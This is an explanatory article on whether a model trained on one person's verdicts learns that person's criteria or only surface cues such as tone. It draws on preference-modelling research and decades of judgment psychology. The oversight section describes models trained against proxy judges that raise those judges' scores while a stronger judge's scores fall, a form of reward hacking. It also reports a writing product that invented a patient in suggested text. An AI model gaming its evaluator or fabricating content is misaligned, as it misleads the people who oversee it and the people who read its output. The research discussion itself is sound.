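# Does a model trained on one person's judgments learn their reasons or their surface style?

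## What would it mean for a model to learn a person's reasons?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to write, answer questions and assess other texts. Developers can give such a model one person's past judgments and have it judge new cases as that person would. The person might be an editor, an expert who rates arguments, a court judge or somebody who once filled in a long survey. When the model agrees with the person, it may be responding to what the person looks for, or to something that merely correlated with it in the examples, such as the tone of the pieces the person tended to turn down.

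Suppose a developer trains a model on ten years of submissions to a magazine and the editor's decision on each. The model then accepts or rejects next month's submissions, with a short note to each writer, and the editor checks a sample and agrees with most of the decisions. This agreement doesn't establish that the model has learned what the editor wants, because the model could resemble the editor in several largely unrelated ways.

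### Voice, verdicts and reasons

The model's notes might match the editor's voice, meaning the wording, tone and rhythm of the editor's own prose. Its verdicts might also match the editor's, where a verdict is an acceptance or rejection, a rating, or a choice between two texts. Finally, the model might reach its verdicts for the editor's reasons, meaning that the same properties of a text affect both their verdicts by about the same amount. The editor's criteria are the properties that actually affect the editor's verdicts, each with its weight.

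Saying that a model has learned a person's reasons can mean that its verdicts would change with the text as the person's would, whether or not the model deliberates. If an editor rejects a passage for an unsupported claim, and someone adds support without changing anything else, the model should switch to accepting the passage wherever the editor would. If someone changes only something the editor ignores, the model's verdict should stay the same. Learning in this sense comes in degrees, since a model could respond to only half of the right properties, or to all of them with the wrong weights. Agreement between the model's verdicts and the person's is not enough to show that the model has learned the reasons. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) makes this point about two released models that predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper.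 The fact that they rank papers similarly does not show that they respond similarly when someone edits a paragraph.

A developer also can't simply ask the editor for the criteria. The editor's stated reason for a verdict may differ from the actual reason, and sometimes the editor has no reason ready to give. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop that tried to draw up an editorial standard for AI-generated text. The organizers built it around real editing work because editors became aware of parts of the standard only when they saw a particular text and immediately knew what to do with it.

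"Style" is ambiguous here because it could mean the editor's own writing style or the style of the submissions, which other people wrote.

Grammarly's Expert Review feature shows what happens when an editor's writing style is mistaken for their editing criteria. The writing assistant launched the feature in August 2025, giving paying users AI-generated editing advice under the names of real writers without their consent. The technology journalist Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, tried it on a colleague's account of a protest. The advice under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, was to open with sensory imagery. The explanation given was that Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* draws readers in with vivid detail. The feature treated the way Carreyrou writes a book as evidence of what he would ask for in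 someone else's column. Newton, whom the journalist Kara Swisher has often advised, found the advice under Swisher's name nothing like her own.

A worse case involved advice offered under the name of the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, who described it in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026). For a news article about hospital websites passing private health information to Facebook, the product suggested a new opening about a patient named Laura, whom it had made up. Angwin calls this deception, and no news editor could accept it, however well written. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes her complaint about the voice of another sentence offered in her name, which she found clunky and oddly unspecific. These few examples were chosen by people with good cause to be annoyed and don't establish an error rate, but they do show advice failing on voice and on criteria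 separately.

A model can at least learn an author's voice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short imitations of well-known authors by models and by trained writers. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations. After the models were further trained on an author's complete works, such readers judged their excerpts closer to the author's style than the human ones. The study tested only prose, so it doesn't show whether the resulting model would pick the same manuscripts as the author.

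A model that has taken on someone's way of writing might not have taken on their taste, because writing and judging can change separately inside a model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and measured each stage both as a writer of short stories and as a judge of them. The training made the stories more predictable. Measured with a model from the opposite family, one family's stories became 7 to 9 percent less surprising and the other's about 24 to 25 percent less. But when the researchers asked the models which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, though the data could not rule out growth of about five points for the most unequal pairs. The influence of a story's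 length did grow. None of the models was trained to copy an individual, so the result bears only indirectly on the editor's case.

A different problem is that stylistic features of the submissions, such as length, layout and a confident tone, are easy to detect and often correlate with what the person is really judging. A feature that predicts verdicts in the training data but isn't one of the person's criteria is a shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting patterns and markers of confidence as common shortcuts. But whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the person. Some editors reject breathless prose because they cannot stand it, so tone is a good thing for a model of such an editor to learn. It is often hard to tell whether a feature is a shortcut or one of the person's criteria. In the *PRISM-X* (2026) experiments, models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote longer replies,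 and length predicted which replies people preferred. People may have wanted length itself or something that long replies tend to contain.

### How a model comes to imitate a judge

Developers start from a base model, meaning the language model before it has received anything about the person. They then have roughly four options.

Developers can fine-tune a model on a person's writing, such as an editor's columns and letters. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The model predicts each next word in the text, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Unless the columns and letters discuss submissions, they contain none of the editor's verdicts.

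Developers can fine-tune a model on a person's ratings. If the person is an editor, the input is a submission and the correct output is the editor's recorded decision or score. This training rewards the model for matching the editor's verdict, regardless of how it reached that verdict.

One option is to prompt the model without changing its weights, by putting a description of the editor, a list of rules or a handful of past decisions in the input before the new submission. This takes little effort and is easy to revise, but the model can use only what fits in the input and what it had already learned about good editing in general.

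Or they can train a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives every text a score such that the texts the person prefers score higher. The usual data are pairs: the editor sees texts A and B and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) traces to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and describes as the default for this purpose:

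P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of text A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The chance that the editor picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, two points 88 percent and three points 95 percent. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, only the difference matters.

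Training adjusts r to make the editor's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen text scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected text scores higher. Most preference models pool many people's choices, but the formula also works for one person's, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate model for each user. The formula doesn't require r to represent the editor's reasons. The score can be any function of the text that the model can compute, so if tone predicts the choices, a score that tracks tone can keep the penalty low.

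### A worked example

Suppose the archive holds 100 submissions, and the editor rejected exactly the fifty that contain an unsupported claim. The rejected pieces also tended to have a breathless tone, which the editor does not care about.

| | Breathless | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim (rejected) | 45 | 5 |
| No unsupported claim (accepted) | 5 | 45 |

The rule "reject breathless prose" correctly predicts 45 of the rejections and 45 of the acceptances, so it matches 90 of the 100 verdicts. The rule "reject unsupported claims" matches all 100. A developer who saw only the 90 percent score would probably be pleased with it, and might attribute the 10 mismatches to inconsistency in the editor's judgments.

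Now suppose a second batch of 100 texts arrives. Again, 50 make unsupported claims, but this time every text has a calm tone, which could easily happen if writers ran their drafts through a chatbot before submitting. The tone rule accepts all 100 texts, so it matches only 50 of the editor's verdicts, no better than chance. The 50 texts it wrongly accepts all make unsupported claims, and the editor is there to keep such texts out. The rule about unsupported claims again matches all 100 verdicts.

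A preference model can end up in the same position. Pairing each accepted text in the archive with each rejected one gives 2,500 pairs. In 2,025 of them the accepted text is calm and the rejected one breathless, in 25 the reverse is true, and in the remaining 450 both texts have the same tone. If the score can depend only on tone, the best fit puts calm texts about 4.4 points above breathless ones, which gives a probability of almost 99 percent that the editor will prefer the calm text. On the polished batch, the same model gives every text the same score, so either text in a pair has a 50 percent probability of being preferred.

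A model could still avoid the shortcut. The two rules give different verdicts on ten texts in the archive, the five calm rejections and the five breathless acceptances, so a model able to recognize an unsupported claim would fit the archive better by using that ability. But recognizing an unsupported claim takes knowledge of the subject, while tone is visible in the first sentence. If the editor is at all inconsistent, the model can treat the ten exceptions to the tone rule as noise. With fewer exceptions, the data may not be enough to distinguish the rules. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true scoring function from wrong ones that fit equally well.

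### Why it matters for the oversight of AI

Much of what AI systems do can be checked against a clear standard. A program passes or fails its tests, and a computer can check a formal proof. No such standard exists for whether a philosophical argument is good or a research plan is worth a year's work, so the best available one may be a trusted person's judgment. Such people are few, and they work slowly. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 951 argument critiques, of which one person rated 946. The obvious remedy is to train a model on the trusted person's judgments and have it make the remaining ones.

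Some developers already try explicitly to capture experts' reasons. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviews experts about their reasoning as well as their conclusions, turns their answers into editorial standards, and builds automated judges to apply them. A person inspects a record of the judge's steps after each revision, but Forum AI evaluates the finished judge by its agreement with expert labels, which measures only its verdicts. A judge could agree closely with the labels and still rely on something the experts would reject.

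The copy's mistakes matter more when developers use it to train other models. The new model produces text, the copy scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If the copy of the editor marks down breathless prose but overlooks unsupported claims, the easiest way to score well is to write calmly, whether or not the claims are supported. Training would then produce texts much like the polished batch in the example, for which the copy's scores are useless.

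Experiments with models as the trusted judge show this kind of divergence. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small judges on a larger judge's scores, then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from it kept rising, but their scores from the larger judge eventually fell.

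Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to keep the copy accurate by getting fresh feedback from the expert during training. They measured how much of the improvement from training a model directly on the expert's scores could be recovered by training on a copy's scores instead. Copies that were given the expert's judgments in the prompt, as worked examples or a written list of grading rules, recovered at most about 35 percent. Copies fine-tuned on the expert's full written assessments recovered between 80 and 100 percent. A copy fine-tuned on the scores alone went wrong much sooner, within 200 training steps of every update. This is at least suggestive about whether copies learn reasons, since the written assessments contain the expert's account of why a text is good and the scores do not. But the expert was itself a language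 model, which may be easier to copy than a person, whose written account can leave out what actually decided the judgment.

A model that learned a person's reasons exactly would still have that person's limits. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expresses doubt that better selection and training of human judges will be enough for tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgment is limited. If an editor misses a subtle kind of unsupported claim, a faithful copy would miss it too, in far more texts than the editor could ever have read.

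## Can a person's judgments reveal the reasons behind them?

Psychologists were modeling individual people's judgments decades before language models existed. Many studied clinicians who judged patients from a sheet of test scores. A clinician's reasons are easier to infer than those of an editor reading manuscripts, because the researcher knows exactly what the clinician saw and has it in numbers. If researchers can't infer the reasons even in this case, they are unlikely to be able to when the judgments are about whole texts.

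### Formulas that reproduce a clinician's verdicts

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the basic method. Call each piece of information about a patient a cue. The clinician sees the cues X1, X2 and so on up to Xk, and gives a numerical rating J. The researcher then looks for weights b1 to bk that bring the sum

J′ = b1X1 + b2X2 + … + bkXk

as close as possible to the clinician's actual ratings. The usual procedure is linear regression, which picks the weights that make the total squared difference between J′ and J as small as possible. A large weight means that the predicted rating changes a lot when that cue changes and the others stay the same.

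Hoffman reports results for two people who rated the intelligence of 100 individuals from nine cues. The best formula for predicting each judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with those of Judge 15 and 0.83 with those of Judge 18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both judges rated the same profiles again some days later, and their first and second ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.84 respectively. The formula therefore matched Judge 15's ratings more closely than the judge's own second ratings did. After a correction for this inconsistency, the formula explained all the variation in Judge 15's ratings and all but about 18 percent in Judge 18's.

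We can't conclude that Judge 15 was mentally adding up weighted scores. Hoffman used algebra to explain why. Suppose J′ = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings very well, and X and Y are positive. Then J′ = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them exactly as well, because the two expressions are always equal. Working out the second takes quite different steps from working out the first, but we couldn't tell from the ratings which the judge had done.

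Hoffman called a representation of a judge "paramorphic" when it gives the right ratings but leaves open how the judge arrived at them. The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite is called a paramorph of aragonite. Both minerals are calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so a chemical analysis correctly identifies their composition but can't tell them apart.

The square-root example poses little problem for identifying the judge's criteria, though. Both formulas give the same result for every possible X and Y, so they imply the same criteria and differ only in the mental arithmetic. Formulas that agree on the cases in the archive but disagree on others are a more serious problem.

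### Why correlated cues hide the weights

Suppose a clinician rates how ill patients are from two scores, one for anxiety and one for sleeplessness, and the two scores are equal for every patient in the archive. A formula that puts most of the weight on anxiety could then give the same ratings as one that puts most of it on sleeplessness.

| Patient | Anxiety (X) | Sleeplessness (Y) | 0.8X + 0.2Y | 0.2X + 0.8Y |
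|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the archive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, in the archive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C, in the archive | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D, new | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

We can't tell the two formulas apart using the archive, and adding a thousand more patients like A, B and C would not change that. But patient D, who is anxious but sleeps well, gets a high rating from one formula and a low rating from the other.

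Real cues are seldom perfectly correlated, so the data usually favor one weighting, but they may favor it only weakly. If the two scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.9, the two formulas' ratings correlate at 0.96. A clinician who weighted the scores equally would produce ratings that correlate at 0.99 with both. Ordinary inconsistency in a clinician's ratings easily hides differences this small. In regression, the sampling variance of each weight grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two cues. To estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated cues, the researcher therefore needs about five times as many verdicts at r = 0.9 and about 50 times as many at r = 0.99.

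Regression can even give a large weight to a cue the judge never saw. In an example Hoffman borrowed from a statistics textbook, the first cue correlates with the ratings at 0.4, the second does not correlate with them, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. Regression gives the first a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.57. The second cue gets its weight because subtracting it removes a part of the first cue that is unrelated to the ratings, which would happen even if the judge had never seen the second cue.

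Hoffman's remedy was to report "relative weights". A cue's relative weight is its regression weight times its correlation with the ratings, divided by the square of the whole formula's correlation with the ratings. In the example this gives 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second, a much more sensible description. But the calculation uses the same regression weights, so when two cues nearly coincide, the relative weights are uncertain too.

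When someone makes judgments from a sheet of test scores, researchers at least know which cues to consider. But nobody can list every property of a text that might influence a reader, so a model of judgments about texts can rely on a property that no one thought to measure.

### The lens model equation

Researchers who also know how each case turned out can study how good the judge is and why. The standard tool is the lens model, in which the cues stand between the judge and the fact to be judged, like a lens. In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) credit Hammond with pioneering its use for clinical judgment, following his teacher Egon Brunswik. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann illustrate the model in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* with doctors who look at biopsy slides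 from patients with Hodgkin's disease. The features of the slide are the cues, the doctor's rating of severity is the judgment, and the number of months the patient lived is the outcome.

The researcher fits one formula that predicts the doctor's judgments from the cues, and another that predicts the outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks the doctor's accuracy into parts:

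r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them. It is high when the judge applies something close to a weighted sum, and applies it consistently.
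- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors.

The term with C is the "unmodelled" part. When C is positive, the judge's departures from the fitted formula tend to go in the right direction. The doctor may have noticed something on the slide that is missing from the list of cues, or may combine cues in a way that no weighted sum captures, for instance by treating one feature as alarming only when another is present.

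A clearly positive C is therefore evidence that the judge has reasons the formula missed, but a C of zero doesn't rule such reasons out. If a doctor always rates younger patients as less ill, and age is neither on the list of cues nor related to survival, C stays at zero. The habit only lowers R_s, so it looks like inconsistency. To distinguish the habit from random error, the researcher would need the doctor to rate the same slides twice, as Hoffman's judges did with their profiles, because only the habit would show up both times.

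### Models that outpredict their judge

Suppose a clinic replaces a judge with the formula fitted to that judge's ratings. The formula is consistent, so R_s becomes 1, the unmodelled part becomes zero and accuracy becomes G · R_e. Removing the judge's inconsistency raises accuracy, but losing whatever the judge knew that the formula leaves out lowers it. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked which effect is bigger in practice.

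Goldberg used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the formulas' at 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 percent of the comparisons.

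The equation accounts for this result. With the study's average values, perfect consistency raises the correlation by about 0.07, while losing the part of the judgments that the formulas did not capture lowers it by a little under 0.05. The psychologists did have some valid knowledge that the formulas did not capture, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this knowledge increased it.

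Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. One would expect this if the formulas' advantage came from removing noise, because averaging many people's ratings already cancels most of the random error.

Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports a 1974 test of whether the formulas worked because they had captured each psychologist's real policy. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared the fitted formulas with formulas that had random weights. They put all the cues on a common scale and made sure that each weight had the right sign, so that a better test score, for example, never counted against a student. They did this 10,000 times for each of five tasks. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome, and also includes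 a formula that weights all the cues equally.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
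| Value of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fourth row comes from Dawes's 1971 study of an admissions committee at the University of Oregon. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings predicted better than the committee did, but random weights predicted better than the formula. Across the five tasks, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights in two, better in two and worse in one. So a formula can predict better than a person without having that person's weights. It needs little more than the right direction for each cue and the same rule applied every time.

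Dawes explains this by what decision researchers call a flat maximum, meaning that changing the weights over a wide range hardly changes the result. Even when X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, and the figure is higher when the cues are positively correlated. This is why the clinician's weights were so hard to recover in the example of anxiety and sleeplessness. A crude formula can predict well even if its weights differ from the person's, so its success is poor evidence about how the person judges.

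There is also some direct evidence that Goldberg's formulas left out part of how the clinicians judged, even though a simple formula had beaten most of them at diagnosis. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzes Meehl's data with formulas that account for how widely a patient's scores are scattered. These formulas fit the clinicians' judgments better than a weighted sum did, and the departures from the weighted sum were systematic and made psychological sense.

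Formulas also outperform judges on average across a much larger set of tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 sets of judgments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas fitted to them. The mean of G was 0.81, the mean of R_s was 0.80, and the mean of C was only 0.05. These numbers come from a working version, and the published paper (2008) covers a slightly different collection of 249 tasks from 86 papers. In a later analysis of 31 studies, Kaufmann and colleagues found that correcting for measurement error and similar problems made replacing the judge with a formula look even more successful.

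C was low on average, but in Karelaia and Hogarth's data it was higher for experts than for novices, at 0.17 against 0.03. It was also higher when judges had to work out the cues for themselves than when the experimenter supplied them, at 0.13 against 0.03. The tasks given to experts differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough. But an expert reading a text has to find the cues unaided, and on these figures a simple formula is most likely to leave out something valid when it copies that kind of judgment.

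### Telling what a person wants from how the person errs

When we call part of a person's behavior noise, we assume that the person didn't mean it. That assumption is hard to dispute when the behavior varies randomly, but much less clear when the same pattern recurs every time.

An examiner might always give long essays lower marks than short ones of the same quality. The examiner may value concision and be marking accurately, may have no view about length and simply get tired, or may even value thoroughness but have a systematic bias that lowers the marks of long essays. All three explanations can predict the same mark for every essay, so reading more of the examiner's marks will not show which one is correct.

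Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behavior π is what comes out when the planner acts on the reward function:

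p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows a person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and wants to recover the person's reward function R. Even then, the observer cannot rule out any reward function from observation alone, because every R fits π when paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

Statisticians often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A full explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and computing the behavior from them takes only one more short step. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself.

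Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. One is that the person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. Another is that the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way. Either explanation adds only a few lines to a program that describes the behavior.

A similar change reverses the values attributed to a person. It replaces the reward function in the true explanation with its negative, and the planner with one that plans for the negative of any reward function it is given. The behavior stays the same and the program is barely longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

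The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must include details of the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to get the size of such effects right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the acceptable explanation is longer, and they state it as a conjecture. The other steps of their argument assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is very short.

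An observer who knew everything about the examiner's behavior would know how every change to an essay affects the mark, and would therefore know the examiner's criteria. Correlated cues prevent an observer from learning this much, though a wider range of cases can help. But no range of cases can settle whether the penalty for length reflects something the examiner cares about or a mistake they would want a model copying their judgments to correct.

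To go further, the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they can't be derived from behavior alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that preference models use, since e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) equals sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). The assumption makes the inference possible by treating all errors as random, and rarer when the difference in value is large, so any consistent pattern counts as a preference. If the examiner gives long essays lower marks only because of tiredness, a preference model trained on those marks will still learn a dislike of long essays.

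Under a different assumption, the same marks would lead to a different answer. For example, a developer might decide that a mark is a mistake if the examiner would withdraw it after a night's sleep. People make such judgments about one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. The two are wary of simply relying on the person's own view, because people's assessments of their own values can change with something as small as the order of the questions.

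### Does the person know the reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case for distrusting people's explanations of their own judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their view, someone explaining a choice asks what would plausibly cause such a choice and gives that as the reason, rather than looking inward and reporting what happened. The explanation will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

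In one experiment, 52 passersby at a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested that position might have influenced their choice, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

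In an experiment closer to literary judgment, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the scene without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a physical description of the baby, and some without either. Removing the passages had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene. Yet in this experiment and two similar ones, people said they had been strongly influenced by at least some of the factors that had made no difference.

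People can also mistake an effect of their judgment for its cause. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who disliked him said that these traits had caused their dislike, but the experiment indicates that their dislike made them find the traits irritating.

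Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Among other objections, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that their own results may reflect demand characteristics, which are hints in an experiment's set-up about what answer the experimenter expects. A person asked to name the best of four pairs of stockings, for instance, may well assume that the pairs differ and look for a difference to mention.

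The article also disputes Nisbett and Wilson's inference that if participants explain their behavior in the same way as outsiders who only hear about the situation, both are probably guessing from common theories. A participant who really did know the cause would also agree with an outsider who guessed correctly. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that participants did have access to them. These critics wanted researchers to study the conditions under which people know their reasons, which seems a better question than whether they ever do.

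In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published experiments on what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Most of the time participants did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made, so their explanations could not have described what led to their actual choice. A quick preference between two strangers' faces is very different from an expert's considered verdict, and experts may explain their reasons better on matters they have thought about for years.

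In a small check on a task closer to expert judgment, Hoffman asked the judges of intelligence to divide 100 points among the nine cues according to how much each had mattered to them. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the relative weights from the regression. Judge 15's did not, and differed most on three cues, even though the formula reproduced Judge 15's ratings almost perfectly. Predictive accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a formula agrees with a person's own account of their judgments.

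Hoffman also describes a counseling psychologist, called D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D gave a detailed account of the method, in which some scores counted only in pairs and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a formula to follow this account, and its output correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings. An ordinary weighted sum did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.91. The pairs also had less influence on the ratings than D had said. These results don't prove D's account wrong, because they come from one person and correlations among the personality scores could be hiding some of what D did.

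"D's reasons" could therefore mean either D's criteria or D's stated reasons. A model built from D's account could match the stated reasons but predict the ratings less accurately than a model trained on the ratings. The model trained on the ratings could come closer to D's criteria but contradict D's account of them. If a developer asked D which model better matched D's method, D might well choose the one that predicted the ratings less accurately.

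## What test would tell learned reasons from learned style?

A person's past verdicts can fit several sets of criteria, and the person's own account of their criteria may be wrong. To find out what a model has learned, a developer therefore needs test cases on which the competing explanations predict different verdicts.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which come from the same archive as the training cases but weren't used in training. A high score shows that the model did more than memorize old verdicts, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because whatever correlated with the verdicts in training will also correlate with them in the held-out cases. The rule "reject breathless prose", which matched 90 percent of the verdicts in the editor's archive, would match about 90 percent in a random held-out sample too. A larger sample would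 only make that figure more precise.

The developer can learn more from the same archive by looking separately at the cases where style and substance would lead to different judgments. The editor's archive had ten of these, and the tone rule gets them all wrong. If an archive has too few such cases, the developer can commission more, such as a careful argument in a breathless voice. A model that agrees with the editor on these cases isn't relying on tone. But it could still be relying on another surface property, such as the number of links, because the developer can only test for properties they already suspect.

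### Changing a text and watching the verdict

Paraphrasing tests for many surface features at once. Someone rewrites a submission in different words but keeps its claims and arguments, and the model's verdict should stay the same wherever the editor's would. Translation goes further because it replaces every word. If the verdict stays the same, the model probably doesn't depend on particular phrases. It may still depend on length, layout or the order of the points, which paraphrases and translations tend to preserve. A model that accepted everything would also pass, so passing is weak evidence unless the model's verdicts change when the substance does. A changed verdict is ambiguous too, because the rewriting may have damaged the argument or the model may read the second language badly.

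A more informative test is to make two separate edits to the same text, one that changes whether it meets a criterion and one that changes its style. The table shows how three possible models would judge the original, each edit alone, and both edits together.

| Version | Editor | Model that tracks support | Model that tracks tone | Model that penalizes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, calm | accept | accept | accept | accept |
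| Supported, breathless | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Unsupported, calm | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| Unsupported, breathless | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The model in the last column would match 95 percent of the verdicts in the archive and would respond correctly when someone removes the support from a calm text. Its reliance on tone would show only when someone edits the tone of a supported text.

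It is hard to edit only one property of a text. Adding a source for a claim also makes the text longer and adds a name or a number. To check for these side effects, the developer can instead add an equally long sentence that doesn't support the claim, which should leave the model's verdict unchanged. The editor should also judge the edited versions, mixed in with ordinary submissions, because the developer may be wrong about which edits matter to the editor.

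Developers can also remove the information that a reasoner would need. If a model sees only the headline and layout of a submission and still predicts the editor's verdict well, it has found a shortcut or the headline gives away more than expected. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, mention a known shortcut in multiple-choice reading tests. The option "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer, and models fine-tuned on such tests come to favor it even when it is wrong. If accuracy collapses when the information is removed, that suggests the model was using something in the missing text, but not necessarily as the editor does. The shortened text may also confuse the model because it looks unlike anything in training.

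Testing the model on a new subject makes many shortcuts useless. A model trained on an editor's verdicts about health reporting may have learned that certain topics or sources usually lead to rejection, and those associations won't help it with economics. Tone is more likely to remain a useful shortcut, since writers can sound breathless about any subject. A model that has learned some of the editor's reasons could also fail the test, because it could know that the editor wants claims supported without knowing what counts as support in economics.

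The developer could also ask the model to explain its verdicts, then compare its explanations with the editor's. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a model's explanation, like a person's, may not describe what caused the verdict. But the developer can use the explanation to decide what to edit. If it cites an unsupported claim in the third paragraph, the developer can add support and see whether the verdict changes.

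### Data in which the criterion decides

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset in which general good taste doesn't help. Each item has a request, two replies and two criteria, and each criterion favors a different reply. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply discusses vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second discusses sales and supply chains. The first is better if the criterion is use of nutritional facts and historical data, and the second is better if the criterion is coverage of the effect on the food industry.

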